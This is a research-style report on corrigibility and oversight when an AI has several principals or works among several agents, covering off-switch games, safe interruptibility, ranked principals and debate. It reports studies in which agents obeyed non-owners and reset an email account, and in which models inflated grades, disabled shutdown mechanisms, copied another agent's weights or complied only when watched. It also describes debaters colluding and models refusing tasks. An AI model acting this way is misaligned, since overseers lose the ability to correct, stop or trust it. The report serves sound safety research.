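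*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) showed that fixed weights stop being optimal when the principals have different beliefs. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, but if Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$ instead of the 20 from an even split. No fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake, and outside that range it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour.

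In general, Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal agent has to multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that this principal had given to what the agent has since observed:

$$w_i^{\text{new}} \propto w_i \times P_i(\text{observations})$$

Suppose two principals start with equal weights, and one forecasts a 90% chance of rain while the other forecasts 10%. If it rains, the products are $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ and $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, which become weights of 0.9 and 0.1 when rescaled to add up to 1. After a second rainy day with the same forecasts, the weights are about 0.99 and 0.01.

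The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but these weights determine whose interests the robot serves. The robot judges an action's value to Alice by her beliefs and its value to Bob by his, rather than blending the two forecasts into one. Mild disagreements may not change what the robot does. If Alice and Bob had been only 60% sure, the weights after a red cake would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still split the cake.

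The result requires that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and that they take no further part once the agent is running. It doesn't determine the starting weights, which the principals have to bargain over. Policies are also judged by what the principals expected beforehand, so one who makes several bad forecasts may end up with almost no weight, even though he still needs help as much as before. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the arrangement lasts only if the principals still uphold it after their implicit bets are settled. Bob, for example, would have good reason to switch the robot off as soon as he saw a red cake.

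If two countries can't agree on a policy for a shared AI system, each may build its own, and the resulting race would leave both with less time for safety work. An agreement that lets each side bet on its own view of the future should be easier to reach, though the side that loses the bet may not keep to the agreement.

### The cost of reaching agreement

Principals could instead talk until they agree. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asked how much communication this takes. In his model, $N$ agents, a term that here includes people, have to agree on $M$ objectives. They succeed if, for each objective, any two of them give estimates of its value that differ by at most $\varepsilon$, except with some small probability $\delta$. He proved that in the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

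$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, however intelligent they are. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

The $N^2$ comes from adding up the communication between every pair of agents. That step is questionable, because a single message can inform many agents at once. The bound is also small at ordinary scales. With 100 agents, 100 objectives and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is about 6.6 million bits, or less than a megabyte, if the unknown constant is 1.

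The method that Nayebi proves will work is far more expensive. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, gives an upper bound on the order of

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2 \delta^2}$$

messages, where $D$ is the number of possible states of the world for a task. With the same numbers and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is $10^{28}$. The true cost of agreement could lie anywhere in this enormous gap. For one restricted class of methods, in which each message changes beliefs only gradually and the agents first settle on common starting beliefs, Nayebi proves that the minimum cost also grows with $D$. This is a more serious obstacle, since 50 yes-or-no facts already allow about $10^{15}$ states.

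One objection is that language models learn much about human values from their training text, so most of the communication may already have happened. In the discussion under Nayebi's summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, one side replied that the bound applies wherever the bits come from. The other side agreed but pointed out that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about $10^{15}$ bits, and that some bits are much easier to get than others. Both points seem right, because the bound applies to the amount of information agreement requires and not to the effort of getting it.

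Nayebi concludes that people should settle on a short list of values for AI systems instead of trying to encode every value. His bounds assume that everyone communicates honestly, and he notes that strategic misreporting can only make agreement harder. The parties can also agree and still be wrong.

### Whose stop order counts

A corrigible agent accepts correction from its principal, and a team can be that principal if it has a procedure for deciding what it wants. But orders come from individuals. When one person gives two conflicting orders, the agent should usually follow the later one, because that person has probably changed their mind. If the agent applies the same rule to a team, it obeys whoever spoke last. Four partners could tell it to sell a building, and the fifth could cancel the sale by writing after them. The agent has to know whether a message is one vote in an unfinished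 decision or a new decision by the whole team.

Stop orders are harder still. In the off-switch game, a robot defers to a human because her choice reveals whether an action is good for her. With two people, one person's choice reveals less about whether the action is good overall. Suppose an action is worth 6 to Ann and −4 to Ben, and Ben orders the robot to stop. A robot that maximises their total and knows these values will carry on, because the total is 2. Uncertainty about people's goals therefore doesn't give the robot a reason to obey each of them. For every principal to be able to stop the agent, someone has to build in a separate rule.

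The choice of rule matters, for example, when three people each independently notice a harmful action 60% of the time and wrongly stop a harmless one 1% of the time.

| Rule | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person can stop the agent | 94% | 3% |
| Two of the three must agree | 65% | 0.03% |

Letting any member stop the agent is the better rule when a pause does little harm and the agent can resume later. It is the worse rule when stopping halfway does damage, or when one member might threaten to stop the agent to extract concessions from the others. A team could also let anyone stop the agent but require a majority to restart it.

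### Ranking the principals

AI companies have mostly ranked the sources of instructions instead of using weights or votes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, aims to serve users and developers while preventing serious harm and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational damage. Because these goals can conflict, it tells the model to follow a "chain of command". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions may come from OpenAI, developers who build products on the model, or users, and that each has a level of authority. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, lists the levels in the *Model Spec*'s December 2025 edition as root, system, developer and user.

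In a ranking of principals, the top level decides first, and each lower level chooses from the options left open by the levels above. This is close to the one-person rule that Gibbard's theorem allows, repeated at each level. Unlike in Harsanyi's weighted sum, a large benefit to a user can't outweigh an explicit rule from a higher level, even when the rule matters little in that case. But a ranking removes much of the incentive to exaggerate, because a user can't override a developer by pretending to care more.

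If an agent ranks its principals, a lower-ranked principal may still be able to override the developer by pretending to be the developer. Ranking reduces the benefit of lying about what you want, but it gives people more reason to lie about who they are. A ranking also can't by itself resolve a conflict between two people at the same level, such as two users who share an assistant.

### Agents that obeyed the wrong people

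In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and 36 other researchers tested how well agents keep track of authority in a small live deployment. They set up six agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, using OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine and access to Discord, and the agents also managed email accounts. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

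In this report's terms, the owner was the principal and most of the other people were not, but the agents often ignored this difference. They ran file commands for almost anyone who asked, as long as the request didn't look obviously harmful. In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email account. It asked the researcher, not its owner, for confirmation before going ahead. The agent lost access to its mail, but the secret remained recoverable. Requiring an agent to wait for human approval doesn't keep it under its principal's control if it accepts approval from someone who isn't a principal.

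Shapira and colleagues trace such failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a consistent picture of whom the agent serves, who else is involved and what it owes each of them. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever wrote most urgently, most recently or most coercively. OpenClaw's instructions named an owner, but the model couldn't verify who was writing. A language model also receives instructions and documents as one stream of text, which Shapira and colleagues consider a structural weakness that no simple patch will fix. They connect several cases to corrigibility, because agents that nominally accepted human authority mishandled attempts to override them or followed those attempts selectively.

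Messages from other agents were sometimes harmful and sometimes useful. One agent kept rules for its behaviour in a document that an outsider could edit, then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. In a different case, an agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked like an attempt to manipulate them both, and the agent it warned became more cautious and asked its owner for guidance. It would be safer for agents to treat such messages as information rather than orders, because they could then heed warnings without obeying and spreading an outsider's rules, though false information can also do harm.

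Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities, so their study shows that these failures can happen but doesn't estimate how often. They also went against OpenClaw's security advice, under which its agents are not meant to deal with several users, and gave the agents unrestricted access to their own machines. Newer models may be better at recognising their owners. Because the study was exploratory, it can't show how much of the trouble came from having many people involved and how much unreliable agents would have caused with just one person.

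Ordinary safeguards outside the model can prevent some of the failures. A mail system that required the owner's password for a reset would have blocked the request, whatever the agent believed about the researcher. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST named the identity and authorisation of agents as priorities for new standards. Such checks can establish who gave an order and what that person may do, but if two rightful owners give opposite orders, the agent still needs a rule for choosing between them.

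## Whether agents that accept shutdown alone still accept it in a group

An agent may know whose stop order counts and still not wait for it, because other agents have made waiting less attractive. The main theory of how this happens builds on the off-switch game. In that game, a robot that is unsure what a rational human wants does best to wait for her approval instead of acting or switching itself off. With several robots, this result holds only under further conditions.

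### Why a single agent waits

Let $u$ be the value of the action to the human, which the robot doesn't know. Switching off is worth 0. A rational human allows the action only if $u$ is positive, so a robot that waits gets $u$ or 0, whichever is larger. It can't do better by deciding in advance:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[u],\,0)$$

In the earlier example, where $u$ was equally likely to be 6 or −4, waiting beat acting by 2, the average harm the human prevents (half of 4). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks $u$ could be either positive or negative.

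They also studied a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability

$$\pi(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u/\beta}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable human. At $\beta = 1$, she allows an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth 3 about 95% of the time. A robot shouldn't always defer to such a person. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

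Suppose the robot's belief about $u$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a formula for the gain from waiting, but not a simple break-even point. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found one. The robot waits if and only if

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

To see why, take a positive $\mu$, so that acting beats switching off. The gain from waiting instead of acting is

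$$\mathbb{E}[u\,\pi(u)] - \mathbb{E}[u] = -\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{u}{e^{u/\beta}+1}\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-u/2\beta}\cdot\frac{u}{e^{u/2\beta}+e^{-u/2\beta}}\right]$$

Multiplying a bell curve by $e^{-u/2\beta}$ gives another bell curve of the same width, scaled by a positive constant, with its mean lowered by $\sigma^2/2\beta$. The remaining fraction has opposite values at $u$ and $-u$, so its average has the same sign as the new mean, $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$. Because of the minus sign in front, waiting is better when $\mu$ is below $\sigma^2/2\beta$. When $\mu$ is negative, the robot compares waiting with switching off, and the same argument applies with the signs reversed.

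The limit is 0.5 when $\sigma = \beta = 1$. A robot with $\mu = 0.4$ waits, one with $\mu = 0.6$ acts, and one with $\mu = -0.6$ switches itself off. Doubling $\sigma$ raises the limit to 2, and doubling $\beta$ instead lowers it to 0.25.

Designers can't simply make a robot very unsure of everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn about $u$ only from the human's decision. If it could learn about $u$ another way, it might gain by disabling the switch, gathering the information, and then deciding for itself.

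### Two agents in a crisis

Agrawal and colleagues extended the game to several agents that choose at the same time. They call an agent *individually corrigible* if, when all the other agents are off, it values waiting at least as much as acting or switching off. A group is corrigible if "everyone waits" is a pure Nash equilibrium and if, in every pure equilibrium, each agent values waiting at least as much as its other options.

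In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrated the idea with two countries whose agents both detect a threat to the world's undersea cables. Each agent can respond at once, wait for its government, or shut down. The payoffs, with agent 1's first, are:

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
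| **Agent 1 is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent is off, an agent gets 5 for waiting and 4 for acting, so each agent is corrigible on its own. If both agents wait, one that switches to acting gets 4 instead of 6, so both waiting is an equilibrium. But if both act, one that switches to waiting gets 2 instead of 3, so both acting is also an equilibrium, and the group fails the definition.

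The definition is strict here because it treats this group the same as one whose agents always act. If agent 1 thinks agent 2 will wait with probability $q$ and otherwise act, waiting is worth $6q + 2(1-q) = 4q + 2$ and acting is worth $4q + 3(1-q) = q + 3$, so agent 1 waits if $q$ is more than 1/3. Each agent therefore acts only if it thinks the other will act with probability at least 2/3. The strict standard is sensible if nobody can tell which equilibrium the agents will reach, but it doesn't measure how likely the bad one is.

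The payoffs are invented, and the game lies outside the framework of Agrawal and colleagues' theorems because it has two governments that are partly rivals. The theorems concern agents that serve one human and want the same thing, so failure there is more surprising.

### When the agents' work is independent

In that framework, the human and both agents receive the same payoff. It is $u_1$ if only agent 1's action goes ahead, $u_2$ if only agent 2's does, and $f(u_1,u_2)$ if both do. The agents may disagree about these payoffs. If both wait, the human chooses whether to allow both actions, just one, or neither. She picks an option worth $v$ with probability proportional to $e^{v/\beta}$.

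The simplest case is *additive* payoffs, where $f(u_1,u_2) = u_1 + u_2$. One agent might be ordering office chairs while another renews an insurance policy. The four weights in the human's choice then add up to a product:

$$e^{(u_1+u_2)/\beta} + e^{u_1/\beta} + e^{u_2/\beta} + 1 = \left(e^{u_1/\beta}+1\right)\left(e^{u_2/\beta}+1\right)$$

She therefore chooses as if she were making two separate decisions, one about each action. Whatever agent 2 does adds the same amount to each of agent 1's options, so it can't change which is best. If each agent strictly prefers to wait when it is alone, "everyone waits" is the only pure equilibrium, so in this case agents that are corrigible alone are also corrigible in a group. The proof works for any number of agents and makes no assumption about the shape of their beliefs.

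### When one action changes the value of another

Now let $f$ be any function, and suppose that agent 2 acts without asking. Agent 1's action then changes the total from $u_2$ to $f(u_1,u_2)$, so it contributes

$$z = f(u_1,u_2) - u_2$$

If agent 1 waits, the human chooses between $u_2$ and $u_2 + z$. This is the single-agent game with $z$ in place of $u$, so agent 1 waits if and only if it would wait alone with an action worth $z$. Agrawal and colleagues call this the *marginal contribution principle*. The limit $\sigma^2/2\beta$ therefore applies to the mean and variance of $z$.

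Suppose $\sigma = \beta = 1$ and the two actions are worth an extra 0.15 if both go ahead, perhaps because two adverts reinforce each other. An agent with $\mu = 0.4$ waits when alone, since 0.4 is below 0.5. If the other agent acts, the expected contribution rises to 0.55, which is above 0.5, so the agent acts too. If both agents have these beliefs, both acting is an equilibrium.

Acting is worth only about 0.016 more than waiting, but bonuses can accumulate in larger groups. If every pair of actions is worth an extra 0.15 and three other agents are already acting, the fourth agent's action brings an extra 0.45. Even an agent with $\mu = 0.1$ would then act without asking.

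Agents can also fail to wait because they disagree. Suppose a firm with one marketing manager splits its budget 40/60 if it runs both of two advertising campaigns, so that the joint payoff is $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$. An agent controls each campaign. Each expects its own campaign to be worth +0.4 and the other's to be worth −0.4, again with $\sigma = \beta = 1$ and independent errors. If the other campaign is already running, launching a second one moves part of the budget to it:

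| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What its action adds if the other acts | $0.4(u_1-u_2)$ | $0.6(u_2-u_1)$ |
| Expected value | $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$ | $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$ |
| Variance | $0.4^2 \times 2 = 0.32$ | $0.6^2 \times 2 = 0.72$ |
| Highest expected value at which it waits | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Widest gap between the campaigns at which it waits | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Each agent sees a gap of 0.8 between the two campaigns, which is more than either limit, so both act. Each would have waited if it had been alone, because 0.4 is below 0.5. Shrinking an agent's share of the budget lowers its limit because the manager errs more often when less is at stake, which gives the agent less reason to trust her decision.

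Agrawal and colleagues work out the full game with slightly stronger opinions, +0.48 and −0.48. "Everyone acts" is then the only pure equilibrium. The agents expect −0.10 and 0.10 from it, but would expect 0.39 and 0.40 if both waited. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money, so each agent acts first to prevent that.

### How far the result depends on the model

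The failures in this framework depend on the human's mistakes. If she always picks the best option, waiting is never worse than acting, whatever $f$ is. In the two examples, a moderate improvement in her judgment is enough to prevent the failure. With the bonus of 0.15, an agent prefers to wait even if the other acts once $\beta$ falls below about 0.91. In the budget example, both agents prefer this once $\beta$ falls below 0.5, at which point the manager judges an action worth 1 correctly 88% of the time instead of 73%. Making her more reliable wouldn't help in the cable crisis, where an agent that waits loses ground to a rival.

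The agents' beliefs are also fixed and common knowledge, so each advertising agent knows that the other disagrees with it, and neither changes its mind. Real agents could compare their evidence, which might shrink the gap of 0.8. The bonus example would still hold, because it doesn't involve any disagreement. Better evidence can even make agents less willing to wait, since it lowers $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ fell from 1 to 0.8, the limit for a single agent would drop from 0.5 to 0.32, and an agent with $\mu = 0.4$ would stop asking for approval.

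The agents in the model can't communicate or take turns. In the cable crisis, if one agent could visibly commit to waiting, the other would do best to wait as well (a payoff of 6 rather than 4). A game may also have no pure equilibrium, as happens for some beliefs in the budget example. Under the formal definitions, a group in such a game is neither corrigible nor incorrigible.

Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because even a slight interaction between the actions breaks the guarantee for some beliefs. But many agents have some margin. For example, an agent with $\mu = 0.2$ still waits if the bonus is at most 0.3. A developer who can estimate how much the agents' actions affect one another can therefore check whether a particular team is safe. Based on the marginal contribution principle, the developer could also test each agent both alone and with a partner that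 acts without permission.

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) had already studied a simpler version in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, where two agents can each take one of two actions or ask the human to choose. They define corrigibility more strictly, calling a game corrigible only if its single equilibrium is for both agents to ask. In their model, the human errs with a fixed probability, regardless of the stakes.

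Dable-Heath and colleagues found conditions under which both agents ask the human. One of their cases could represent two industrial robots that are unsure which of two resources to process but can't get in each other's way. Both ask if they are unsure enough and the human is reliable enough. When the agents are unsure whether their interests conflict, both still always ask under some conditions, but under others an agent may ask *more* often as the human becomes less reliable. A designer therefore can't assume that a better overseer will make every group more willing to defer.

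In another model, an agent defends a computer network against an adversary, and only the defender can ask a human for help. If the human is rational and on the defender's side, any real uncertainty about the payoffs makes the defender ask, even with many adversaries. If she chooses at random, the defender never gains by asking. The result assumes that the adversary doesn't know she is there and that she sees its move before she answers, which she might not have time to do in a fast attack.

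### Agents that learn from being stopped

The off-switch game involves a single decision, but an agent that learns by trial and error can also come to avoid situations in which people tend to stop it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains, a human shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. These interruptions reduce the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although the owner would rather have the boxes brought in.

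They call an agent *safely interruptible* if it learns to behave as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Some standard learning methods already have this property. One is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how good action $a$ is in state $s$. After receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it moves that estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The formula uses the best next action, not the one the agent takes, so the estimate is unaffected if a human forces the agent to do something else. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action taken, so interruptions distort what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa fixes this. Interruptions must also leave the agent enough chances to explore.

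Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave its off switch alone, which is the question in the off-switch game, and it doesn't automatically carry over to several agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind him, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam can then no longer brake when he sees snow, although his brakes still work. This problem arises even if each car uses a method that is safely interruptible on its own.

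The original definition relies on the agent eventually learning the best policy, which groups of learning agents often fail to do. El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced it with two requirements. The agents must keep trying every action in every state, and the chance of interruption must not affect what they learn from a given state and action. Whether a group meets these requirements depends on what its members can observe.

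*Joint-action learners* see what every agent did and estimate the value of each combination of actions. Safe interruptibility carries over from individual agents to a group of these learners if each one uses a suitable learning rule, such as Q-learning, and explores enough.

Interrupting one agent can distort what another learns if they are *independent learners*, which see only their own actions. In El Mhamdi and colleagues' counterexample, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward if they match. Agent B currently prefers 1, and a human who interrupts B also makes it choose 1. Suppose that, when not interrupted, B chooses at random 20% of the time. Without interruptions, B chooses 0 in 10% of rounds, so agent A earns a reward in 10% of the rounds in which it chooses 0. If the human interrupts B 90% of the time, that falls to 1%. A then underestimates the value of choosing 0, because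 it can't tell that someone is interrupting B.

Independent learners can recover the guarantee if each of them gets a signal whenever anyone is interrupted and ignores those steps when it learns. Bob's car, for example, would have to know when Adam had taken over. El Mhamdi and colleagues assume that an interruption doesn't depend on the outcome of the step. Without that assumption, if humans stepped in only after a car had reached an icy road, discarding those steps would teach the car that it never reaches one.

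El Mhamdi and colleagues' proof also allows for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, so the agents may have to explore for a very long time. In one of their schedules, the rate of random choices falls with the $m$-th root of the number of visits to a state, where $m$ is the number of agents. With ten agents, the rate is still a quarter of its starting value after a million visits. The results cover agents that store their estimates in a table, and they left neural networks to future work. Someone would also have to build a shared interruption signal for cars from different manufacturers.

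### Agents that must wait, and the agents they create

The agents in the off-switch game wait only because waiting gives them higher utility, so a small bonus can change their behaviour. A designer could instead make waiting a priority in its own right. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five goals in order of importance: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these goals, with weights far enough apart that it won't give up a safety goal for the task.

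For example, suppose an agent scores +1 on the first goal if it waits and −1 if it acts without approval. That goal has a weight of 10, and the task has a weight of 1 and values between −4 and 4. If the other goals are unaffected, waiting gains 20 points on the first goal and loses at most 8 on the task. Unlike in the off-switch game, the human's mistakes can't reverse the agent's choice.

Nayebi proves this for one assistant and one human. The arithmetic should also hold in a group, as long as other agents can't push the value of the task outside its limits. In the cable crisis, such an agent would wait even if its rival acted. But its government would get 2 instead of 3, so the government might be tempted to lower the weight the agent puts on waiting. Critch worries about this competitive pressure, which would fall on the developers even if the agents were perfectly obedient.

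Soares and colleagues required that an agent's subagents and successors also obey shutdown commands, but the best design they examined did not meet this requirement. In a multi-step version of the model, Nayebi lets the agent create subagents and requires each one to inherit the same five goals. This meets the requirement because the designer has built in the inheritance, not because the agent has found a reason to want it. The guarantee does not cover agents that the first agent hires or merely works with.

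The theorem for many steps also requires each safety margin to be larger than a bound on everything the agent could gain later. Under Nayebi's definition of the weights, this is possible only if the discount factor is below 1/9, so that a reward one step away counts for less than a ninth as much as the same reward now. The proof therefore applies only to very short-sighted agents, although the design may also work for others.

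If an attacker can rewrite an agent, no general procedure can decide whether the agent will ever break these rules. Nayebi proves this by showing that such a procedure could also decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops (the halting problem), which is known to be impossible. It is feasible to check whether the agent breaks the rules within a limited number of steps.

### Agents that protect one another

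An agent could accept its own shutdown and still interfere with another agent's. The off-switch models don't include this because each agent in them controls only its own switch.

Potter and colleagues looked for such behaviour in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), a working paper from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. They gave language models office tasks in which following the instructions would lead to another AI agent's shutdown. In one, the model graded the other agent's work, which deserved to fail, and the company would retire the agent if it failed. In another, the model helped clear a server that held the other agent's weights. Notes described how well the two had worked together and gave a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

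Fortune (2026) reported that all seven models tested acted to protect the other agent. Depending on the model and the task, they inflated grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied weights to another server, or followed the rules only when told they were being monitored. Rates varied widely. According to a summary on the Lifeboat Foundation's page *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Gemini 3 Flash tampered with the shutdown mechanism 15% of the time to protect an uncooperative agent and almost 100% of the time to protect a cooperative one.

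*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, retested five of the models. In most scenarios, they again gave more protection to agents with a better record of cooperation. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini with their original set-up, possibly because Google had changed the model in the meantime. Each combination of model, scenario and relationship had 50 runs, so a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

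The replication also ran a control that kept the record of cooperation the same but replaced the AI colleague with a human employee, whom the company would fire after a low grade. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as the AI. That counts against the idea that the models favour other AIs, though a model that falsifies a report is a problem whoever it is protecting. The finding also fits Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026), which suggests that models may have absorbed human habits of loyalty from their training data, or may apply too broadly a rule against causing harm.

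Some models, particularly Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, objected openly and sometimes refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. A refusal can still interfere with oversight, but unlike a false grade, it is visible to the overseer.

Other results from the replication don't point to a simple cause. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally showed less of the behaviour. More reasoning increased it in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. When Kimi K2.5 protected the other agent, its written reasoning nearly always acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and justified the choice, according to another model that classified the transcripts.

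Critics of shutdown experiments argue that the prompts may provoke the behaviour. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers found that models almost never schemed to preserve *themselves* once prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal, and said that businesses hardly ever use such language. Dawn Song, one of Potter's co-authors, replied that her team's prompts did not use it either. In a follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, the team reproduced the behaviour inside two coding tools that developers use, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, and tested how models act when explicitly instructed to comply. The scenarios are still artificial, and they don't show how often a deployed agent would face such a choice.

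Peer-preservation may not be a failure of composition. To show that it is, researchers would need to find models that accept their own shutdown in these scenarios but resist another agent's. Agrawal and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models resisted their own shutdown, sometimes against explicit instructions, so some of the models that protected another agent may not have been corrigible alone.

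## Whether oversight works with many agents, many overseers or copies

Many plans for supervising very capable AI systems rely on AI systems to check one another, but a model that inflates another model's grade to save it from shutdown is a poor overseer. Debate uses two agents, often copies of one model, and has them compete, which is meant to keep them honest. However, its guarantees still assume one judge and one right answer.

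### What debate needs

In Irving and colleagues' protocol, two agents, Alice and Bob, each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent who said the most useful true things. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single disputed point until one side has no answer, so nobody lists all the merits of both places.

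This relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues support it with a theorem about an idealised debate, in which the judge is a fast but limited program $H$ and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice can win by answering yes to a question $q$ exactly when

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1$$

In words, she has an opening statement $x_0$ that lets her answer whatever Bob replies, and keep answering him until $H$ accepts her case. With a suitable $H$, debates of manageable length can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. A judge who sees just one answer and the evidence for it can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

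Counting primes shows how a weak judge can manage this. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below $2^{20}$ (about a million). She also gives a count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half. After 20 rounds only one number is left, which the judge can test directly.

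The argument needs four conditions:

- The game must be zero-sum, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. This gives Bob a reason to point to a false count. If the judge rewarded both agents for seeming honest, both could profit from defending the same false total.
- The agents must not collude. The score gives them no reason to, but they might if they also cared about something else, such as getting the judge to believe the false total. Irving and colleagues also mention an agent that hacks the debate software so that both sides win forever.
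- There must be one judge, or at least one standard of judgment, because $H$ always gives the same verdict on the same statements.
- The question must have an answer that is right whoever is judging.

A debater that is much stronger than its rival could tell lies the rival can't refute, so Irving and colleagues suggest using copies with the same weights. They also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. But copies also share weaknesses, and nobody will point out a flaw that neither can see.

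In a small test, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from random pixels. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, it sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time, although the liar could pick whichever false digit worked best. (The judge's task was also easier in the debate, since it compared two digits instead of ten.)

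### When neither debater can find the flaw

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this by splitting an easy question into parts that nobody can check. Suppose Alice, who is debating Bob, claims that a very large number is prime. A quick test shows them both that it isn't, but neither can find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says none of them contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range, but he can only guess which. If she splits the range he picks into ten again, and so on for five rounds, he has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending on a range that contains a factor. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it has also appeared in experiments with debate.

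*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form a human could judge, instead of going straight to the disputed part.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to splitting questions but gave the two agents different jobs:

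1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. Alice gains, and Bob loses, if they imply that his earlier estimate was wrong in the direction she said.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process for higher stakes.
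5. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

Bob can now give probabilities instead of finding the flaw. In the example with the large number, he can say that the number is certainly not prime, that exactly one of the ten ranges contains its smallest factor, and that each range therefore has a 90% chance of not containing it. Alice can pick a range at random and say that 90% is too low. She is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1, but otherwise she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't profitably challenge, using a limited amount more computation than she does.

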